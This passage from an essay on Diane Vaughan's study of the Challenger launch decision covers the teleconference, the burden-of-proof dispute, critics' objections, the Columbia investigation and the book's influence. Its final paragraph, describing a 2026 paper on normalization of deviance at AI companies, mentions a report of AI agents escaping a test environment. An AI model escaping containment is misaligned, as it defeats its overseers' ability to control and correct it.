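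One of those methods was to demand numbers. Thiokol had justified flying with erosion by calculating its maximum depth and testing a ring with a deeper cut. Boisjoly had no comparable evidence about the cold, only photographs of soot and an engineering argument about the direction of the trend. Meiksins summarizes the book as saying that the lack of unambiguous data kept the engineers from formally and effectively challenging the belief that the O-rings were safe.

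Respect for rank mattered too. One engineer told government investigators in March 1986 that he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but added, "I'm not of that grade structure or anything." Even Boisjoly, who argued hardest against the launch, told the Commission that managers had a right to decide after hearing from engineers.

The reporting rules let the dispute end at Marshall. As Mulloy read them, Aldrich did not need to know about it because no launch rule had been broken. The next morning, an ice crew likewise did not report a reading of about 8°F on the surface of the right booster, near the joint that later failed, because no launch rule covered surface temperature.

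The people at each site also knew only part of what was happening. All three sites muted their lines during Thiokol's discussion, so nobody at Marshall or Kennedy heard Thompson and Boisjoly protest. Just before the break, McDonald had asked Kilminster to consider Hardy's point that the secondary ring would be in position to seal. Hardy took this as support for launching. McDonald spent the next half hour at Kennedy arguing against the launch, but Hardy did not hear him. Hardy and Lucas both said afterwards that they would have acted differently if they had known how many engineers were opposed. NASA and Thiokol never brought the participants together after the accident to compare recollections. Vaughan reports that her reconstruction surprised the people who had been there and shocked some of them.

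This account fits several facts that the amoral calculator theory does not. A manager determined to launch whatever the risk would probably not have promised, as Hardy did, to respect the contractor's veto. Meiksins also finds Vaughan's case against amoral calculation effective on more general grounds, because NASA normally took safety seriously and ignoring a known danger would have been ruinous for it.

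Meiksins is less sure about Thiokol. The company's recommendation not to launch was extremely unusual, and it came without hard evidence and only after NASA had asked. He suspects that this reflected hidden worry inside the company, and suggests that its dependence on NASA may have kept its engineers quiet. Thiokol's executives then shut the engineers out of the final decision. Vaughan allows that the normalization of deviance can make misconduct easier in other organizations, and Meiksins asks why it could not have done so here. He admits he has no proof that it did. But the Commission concluded that Thiokol changed its mind to accommodate a major customer, and evidence that Marshall's managers followed NASA's procedures cannot refute that. Mason testified that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him, but he could be expected to say so whether or not it was true.

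### The burden of proof

Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he did not notice the change until days later. Vaughan argues, in a passage that Allinson quotes, that the burden of proof "shifted because the contractor position shifted." Marshall's job was to challenge whatever the contractor recommended. Contractors normally recommended launching, so the challenges normally favored safety, but when Thiokol recommended a delay, the same kind of challenge favored launching.

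Allinson answers that the burden of proof belongs to whoever proposes to put lives at risk, whatever the contractor says. Nobody could have proved that the launch was certain to fail. Feynman made the same point to Boisjoly at the hearings. He noted that five of the joints had held even on the fatal flight, so a proof that the seals would fail would have been mostly wrong.

Vaughan's account of how the burden of proof shifted may well be right, but Allinson is right about who should have carried it. The record also counts against the idea that Marshall's managers simply challenged everything. They questioned at length the advice to wait, but accepted without any recorded challenge the opposite advice, which Kilminster read from a handwritten page after a half-hour break. If they had been equally skeptical of both, they would have asked what new data had changed Thiokol's mind, and there were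 almost none.

Something similar happened on launch morning, when Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight because of ice on the launch pad. Allinson treats this warning as sufficient reason to delay. The Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous and the ice irrelevant to the accident, but it too observed that NASA seemed to want a contractor to prove that launching was unsafe. This supports Vaughan's view that the problem went beyond a few people at Marshall, and it also makes NASA's conduct look worse.

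### Explaining and excusing

Allinson objects that the word "mistake" suggests a trivial slip and hides the people who made the choice. Vaughan uses it more narrowly, to mean the opposite of misconduct, which by her definition requires breaking rules. She calls the mistake "socially organized and systematically produced", so she does not mean a trivial slip. But her two categories leave no obvious place for negligence, where someone breaks no rule and intends no harm but takes less care than the danger requires. Negligence is the most plausible charge against the managers, and showing that they followed procedure does not rebut it.

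Allinson applies this point to the crew. Nobody had told the astronauts about the O-ring problem, so they could not consent to the risk. John Young, the chief of the astronaut office, later called the joint "the secret seal". Allinson also argues that an emergency can oblige people to go beyond the rules. His comparisons with runaway slaves and the Nuremberg trials are overblown, since those cases involved people who could see the harm in front of them. Reinartz, though, could have told Aldrich about the O-rings without breaking any rule, and he and Mulloy spoke to Aldrich by telephone that night.

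Allinson weakens his case by claiming that nearly 20 engineers voted unanimously against the launch. Only ten people besides the four executives were in the room in Utah, and some of them were managers. The engineers never voted, and Boisjoly complained that nobody had polled him. He testified that the first recommendation was unanimous as far as he knew and that nobody in the room spoke in favor of launching. However, he remembered only himself and Thompson vigorously opposing the launch during the break, and the Commission wrote of "most of the Thiokol engineers". Vaughan reports that some of the 15 working engineers on the teleconference favored launching. Her evidence comes from interviews after the accident, but by then an engineer had little to gain from admitting such a view, which makes it more believable. The engineers probably began the evening without open disagreement and ended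 it divided, with several silent.

The hardest question is whether anyone could have acted differently. Allinson quotes the book as saying that culture had "scripted in advance" the participants' behavior, and that a different decision was "unlikely". He takes this to mean that they had no choice. "Unlikely" does not mean that, but elsewhere the book calls the disaster an "inevitable product" of NASA's organization and technology, so the determinism does come from the book. Boisjoly reacted the same way when he read the manuscript, telling Vaughan, "You make us sound like puppets." She records his anger without rebutting it, and in the same passage calls her own explanation "deterministic".

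The events of the evening do not support so strong a claim. Culture made some choices easier than others, but people in the same organization still chose differently. Lovingood worked in the same culture as Reinartz but thought Aldrich should know. Lund and Kilminster both opposed the launch at first, and Hardy had said he would not overrule them, so the launch would probably have waited if Thiokol's executives had held their position for another hour. Vaughan herself notes that the engineers who opposed the launch had once caused a two-month delay, and that NASA had already postponed Challenger three times.

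Vaughan wanted to find out what would prevent another accident. She argued that replacing the managers would not be enough, because their successors would face the same budgets, rules and habits. That can be true even if the managers were also to blame. Her account explains why the launch seemed reasonable to them and, on the available evidence, clears them of knowingly gambling with the crew's lives. It would excuse them only if it also showed that they could not reasonably have been expected to ask Thiokol what had changed or to tell Aldrich about the dispute. Lovingood's advice earlier that evening is good evidence that they could have been expected to do so.

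## Reviews, the Columbia accident and the 2016 edition

### The first reviews and Perrow's objection

Davies reported that American journalists preparing to mark the tenth anniversary of the accident turned to Vaughan, whose book had just appeared. The press reviews used to advertise the book are naturally favorable. The *Atlantic* called it "a landmark study", and the *New York Times* reviewer wrote that it unraveled the Commission's conclusions one by one. In 1998 the Society for Social Studies of Science gave the book its Rachel Carson Prize, which is awarded for a book of social or political relevance.

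According to the magazine *Astronomy*, social scientists before Vaughan had mostly explained the launch as groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for a close-knit group's suppression of doubt to preserve agreement. They matched his eight symptoms to the launch and found, for example, that NASA was overconfident because it had never lost an astronaut in flight. Groupthink is a theory about small groups, but Vaughan's explanation extended from the engineers' charts to Congress, and organizational scholars admired this reach. *The Launch of STS-51L*, a review named after the flight's official number, called the book the first in-depth sociological analysis of a tragedy to connect the two levels. It quotes Karl Weick, a prominent organizational theorist, who wrote that Vaughan "digs both deeper and higher" than tactics and operations.

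Charles Perrow, whose *Normal Accidents* (1984) had shaped the field, disagreed with Vaughan more seriously. Perrow argued that the parts of some technologies, such as nuclear power plants, interact in such complex ways and are so tightly coupled that small failures combine and spread before anyone understands them. He called the resulting catastrophes normal because they are inevitable, though rare. Vaughan classed Challenger as a normal accident, extending Perrow's idea of a system to include the organization around the technology. Perrow rejected this classification in an afterword to the 1999 edition of his book. He also objected that Vaughan had substituted culture for power.

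Perrow was right about the classification, because one seal failed in a way that engineers had described the night before. Vaughan later moved closer to this view, writing in *System Effects* that both shuttle accidents "might have been prevented" because the long run of warnings had given NASA time to step in.

The objection about power is harder to settle. Vaughan considers power, but she treats hierarchy mainly as a habit that people had absorbed, whereas Perrow saw some people overruling others. Perrow's description fits the break in the teleconference better, because four executives took the decision away from the engineers, but Vaughan's fits the preceding years better, because the engineers themselves had accepted erosion in the charts they wrote.

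### Engineers and historians

There is little documentation of how NASA's engineers responded to the book in 1996. Most of the evidence dates from 2003, after NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) draws on more than 1,200 e-mails that Vaughan received about that accident, some of them from current and former NASA engineers, safety staff and contractors. Many of the writers had read the book and saw parallels, and nobody contradicted her in the first weeks after the accident. She cautions that they were a "select sample" of people who took her for a critic of NASA and were critics themselves. NASA's officials had ignored the book for seven years. Vaughan told the investigators that NASA had never called her about it, although everybody else seemed to have.

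Allan McDonald, the Thiokol representative who had argued for delay at the Kennedy Space Center, published a memoir, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings*, in 2009. He had refused to sign the launch recommendation, and his superior, Joe Kilminster, signed it instead. McDonald describes Thiokol as under commercial threat because NASA was considering a second supplier of motors and had put off signing a large contract for the next batch. Together these could have cost Thiokol more than a billion dollars.

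The philosopher Daniel Little (2019), in *O-rings and production pressure*, compared McDonald's memoir with Vaughan's book and sided with McDonald. He was most surprised by how precise and well supported the engineers' worries had been for at least a year before the accident. He concluded that senior executives at Thiokol and NASA had placed "production pressures and business interests" ahead of safety.

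McDonald's evidence is useful because Vaughan knew less about Thiokol than about NASA. It identifies a strong motive for the company's executives but does not show that they acted on it. McDonald was in Florida during the private discussion in Utah and reconstructed it from what others remembered. Little also found no significant disagreement among the engineers, although Vaughan reports that some favored launching. Little quotes Vaughan's observation that even NASA's most outspoken critics, including McDonald, had not accused anyone of knowingly violating safety rules that night to keep to the schedule. Mel Staffeld, reviewing *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, complained that McDonald never fully explained why he had waited more than two decades to publish.

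Historians of spaceflight have written few assessments of the 1996 book. The closest is *NASA Cultures*, a section of a NASA history volume that prints an essay by Vaughan next to one by Alexander Brown, a historian of technology at MIT. The volume's introduction summarizes her theory respectfully but adds the condition "if one accepts their arguments". Brown compares the official reports on Challenger, Columbia and the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, and finds that the investigators described management as having a history and a culture but treated engineering as timeless technical work.

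Brown argues that engineering had changed too. Computer models had replaced calculations that engineers calibrated by hand, universities taught more science and less design, and NASA's senior managers had moved away from systems engineering as a guiding philosophy. Before Columbia was lost, Boeing engineers used a computer model called Crater to estimate the damage to the shuttle, without knowing the model's limitations. Vaughan traces engineers' judgments mainly to budgets, rank and precedent, so Brown's point about their tools and training usefully adds to her account.

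### Foam and O-rings

In the last paragraph of the 1996 book, Vaughan predicted another accident, because NASA was reproducing the conditions that had led to the first. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas, killing its crew of seven. A large piece of insulating foam had come off the External Tank 81.7 seconds after launch and hit the left wing at about 500 miles per hour. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere 16 days later, hot gas got into the wing and melted its aluminum structure. Launch cameras had recorded the strike. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for satellite photographs of the damage, but NASA's managers refused the request.

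In a Salon interview on the day of the Columbia accident, *First find out what happened — then find out why* (2003), Vaughan saw parallels with Challenger but warned that it was much too early to be definite. A few days later, shuttle program manager Ron Dittemore held up a piece of foam and said he doubted that it could have caused the accident. He said that foam had struck the shuttle on earlier flights and added, "We were comfortable with it." Vaughan received an e-mail headed "Déjà Vu All Over Again!" from the man who had managed NASA's boosters in 1986.

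Vaughan's essay in *NASA Cultures* compares the two histories in detail. NASA came to accept foam damage much as it had accepted O-ring erosion, one safe return at a time. The differences are also informative:

| | O-ring damage | Foam strikes |
|---|---|---|
| When acceptance began | After the second flight, in 1981 | Before the first flight, when designers budgeted for repairing damaged tiles |
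| How NASA saw the problem | An acceptable risk | A maintenance problem |
| Engineers' written concerns in earlier years | A trail of memos | No comparable trail |
| Engineers' request before the disaster | Delay the launch | Photograph the wing in orbit |

The missing memos suggest that NASA had normalized foam damage even more thoroughly than O-ring damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that NASA had stopped flights to fix other technical faults from the same period. Budgets, schedules and hierarchy were the same in those cases, so they cannot by themselves explain why NASA kept flying with the foam problem. Vaughan's explanation for the O-rings, that NASA tolerated damage when the danger looked ambiguous, can account for the difference.

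Columbia fits Vaughan's theory less well on rules. The board blamed, among other things, "an informal chain of command" and decision-making outside the organization's rules. Vaughan says the rest of the board's statement on organizational causes describes Challenger perfectly, but she makes an exception for this item. People can evidently normalize danger whether they follow procedures or bypass them, so the process does not require conformity, which she had treated as the cause of the Challenger disaster.

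*System Effects* explains why the many changes NASA made after 1986 did not prevent a second accident. NASA transferred the managers responsible or let them retire early, set up systems for tracking anomalies and brought astronauts into management. It also created a safety office at headquarters, but without the direct authority over all safety work that the Presidential Commission had demanded. Safety staff at the NASA centers still got their funding from the activities they were supposed to check. The Commission had not asked Congress or the White House to change anything, although they set NASA's budget.

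This history supports Vaughan's claim that replacing the managers would not be enough. It is weaker evidence that structural reform would have worked, because NASA only partly carried it out.

### Vaughan's role in the Columbia investigation

Accounts of Vaughan's role with the board differ. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the board asked her to "sit on" it. A bookseller's description of Vaughan states that she consulted for the board and then wrote a chapter of its report. The introduction to *NASA Cultures* describes her as a member of the board's staff who "largely" wrote chapter 8.

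Her own account in *NASA Revisited* is the most detailed and agrees with the last two. Vaughan was never one of the board's 13 members. She testified as a witness on 23 April 2003, commented on drafts in May and came to the board's offices as a consultant in June. At the end of that month the board put her on its payroll as a researcher. On 21 July she submitted a draft called "History as Cause: Columbia and Challenger", which became chapter 8. The board owned the text and went through it line by line. Its members had her cut it from 25 single-spaced pages to 18, and struck out a sentence in which she named three middle managers and said that responsibility reached higher than them. She reports that all her main points survived.

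Vaughan had begun to influence the board well before she joined. Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired it, read her book two weeks after the accident and recommended it to his colleagues. By the time she arrived in Houston to testify, the members studying NASA's organization already regarded the foam strikes as normalization of deviance. The report's outline had separate chapters on NASA's political and economic history, its structure and culture, and its decisions, matching the three levels of explanation in the Challenger book.

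The outline listed these causes in declining order of importance, and Vaughan persuaded the board to treat them as equal and connected. Gehman resisted at first, saying, "History is a scene setter, not a cause." Vaughan replied that political decisions in Washington and NASA's engineering precedents had both shaped the later choices. Chapter 8 applies this argument to both accidents.

The board's investigators used Vaughan's concepts to sort their evidence, and she helped them interpret it, so their report does not independently confirm her theory. But they had gathered the evidence themselves, and some of it could have contradicted her theory. When she testified in April, there was no evidence that schedule pressure had directly affected the decisions about Columbia. An investigator in the field later found evidence that it had.

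Vaughan admits that she hid her staff position from reporters, who kept interviewing her as an outside scholar, and that she "hung up" her hat as a critical sociologist when she joined the board's staff. She also observes that no competing theory of NASA's part in the accident entered public discussion. This is weak support for her theory, because the board and the press's favorite expert were drawing on the same book.

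NASA's leaders at first rejected the comparison. After Vaughan testified, the agency's head, Sean O'Keefe, said, "Book sales must be up", and one of his associate administrators spent two hours on the telephone denying any similarity between the accidents. The day after the board published its report on 26 August, O'Keefe told reporters that people at NASA were all reading the book, and the associate administrator admitted that he had been wrong. NASA then invited Vaughan to a dinner at headquarters and, in October, to a retreat for 40 of its senior people.

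Vaughan recommended placing sociologists and anthropologists inside NASA to report regularly on its culture. The manager of the space station program wanted to try this, but dropped the plan in February 2004 for fear that the results would conflict with a larger study by a contractor. NASA had given bidders for the larger study three weeks, later extended by ten days, and wanted data on cultural change within six months. Vaughan saw this as the same deadline pressure that the board had just criticized. According to her curriculum vitae, she discussed the book with a panel of NASA leaders in a webcast from the Johnson Space Center on 28 January 2021, the 35th anniversary of the Challenger accident.

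### The 2016 edition and the spread of the term

The University of Chicago Press published an enlarged edition in 2016 for the thirtieth anniversary of the Challenger accident. In its description of the book, the publisher mentions a new preface but no other revision, and the contents list has the original preface, ten chapters and three appendices. The new edition runs to 620 pages, 45 more than the first, which is about what a long preface would need. The 1996 text therefore appears unchanged, including its account of Thiokol, which Vaughan wrote before McDonald's memoir came out.

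The preface gives an insider's view of the Columbia investigation, traces both accidents to the same organizational problems, and describes the consequences for the book and for Vaughan. In her 2006 article, Vaughan writes that she spent three weeks of 12-hour days answering reporters and the public, put aside her current research for months, and feared that she would never regain access to her research sites. She also writes that being useful was "seductive" and made her less alert to the politics of what she was doing.

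By the fortieth anniversary in January 2026, journalists were using her term as a standard explanation. Michigan Public (2026) told its audience that shuttles had kept flying because the known risk had not yet caused a disaster, which is a fair summary of the idea. But the older story of engineers against managers persisted. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried an account of rocket engineers who "all but begged" NASA to call off the launch.

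Vaughan had encouraged wide use of the idea, telling Davies in 1996 that it applied "across the board", from NASA to families. Other writers took it up quickly. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* mentions an early example, an essay by the journalist William Langewiesche that applied the ideas of Perrow, Vaughan and the political scientist Scott Sagan to an airline accident. The idea later spread to medicine. In 2005 a US government website on patient safety summarized Vaughan's book as a study of knowledge scattered among silos, with a tendency toward secrecy inside them, although her own term, structural secrecy, does not imply that anyone is being secretive.

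Even sympathetic summaries leave out parts of Vaughan's argument. Her own publisher, the University of Chicago Press, blamed "a management culture" in *Twenty years after the Challenger* (2006), although she had found that engineers and managers accepted the O-ring damage together. Columbia Magazine describes the deviance at NASA as departures from "safety protocols", whereas she found that managers had complied with them. Enforcing rules helps when staff ignore them, but it would not have helped at NASA, where people followed the review procedure and kept accepting the damage.

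In September 2026, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues applied the idea to artificial intelligence companies in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They keep Vaughan's point that people can follow every procedure and still drift towards disaster. From her work and later studies they take four mechanisms: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and weakening outside oversight. They illustrate these with Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Their evidence about AI companies comes from public sources and includes researchers' resignations over safety, changes to company safety policies and OpenAI's report on AI agents that escaped a test environment in July 2026. They acknowledge that "consistency is not proof", and that much of this evidence would also fit companies that were learning from experience.
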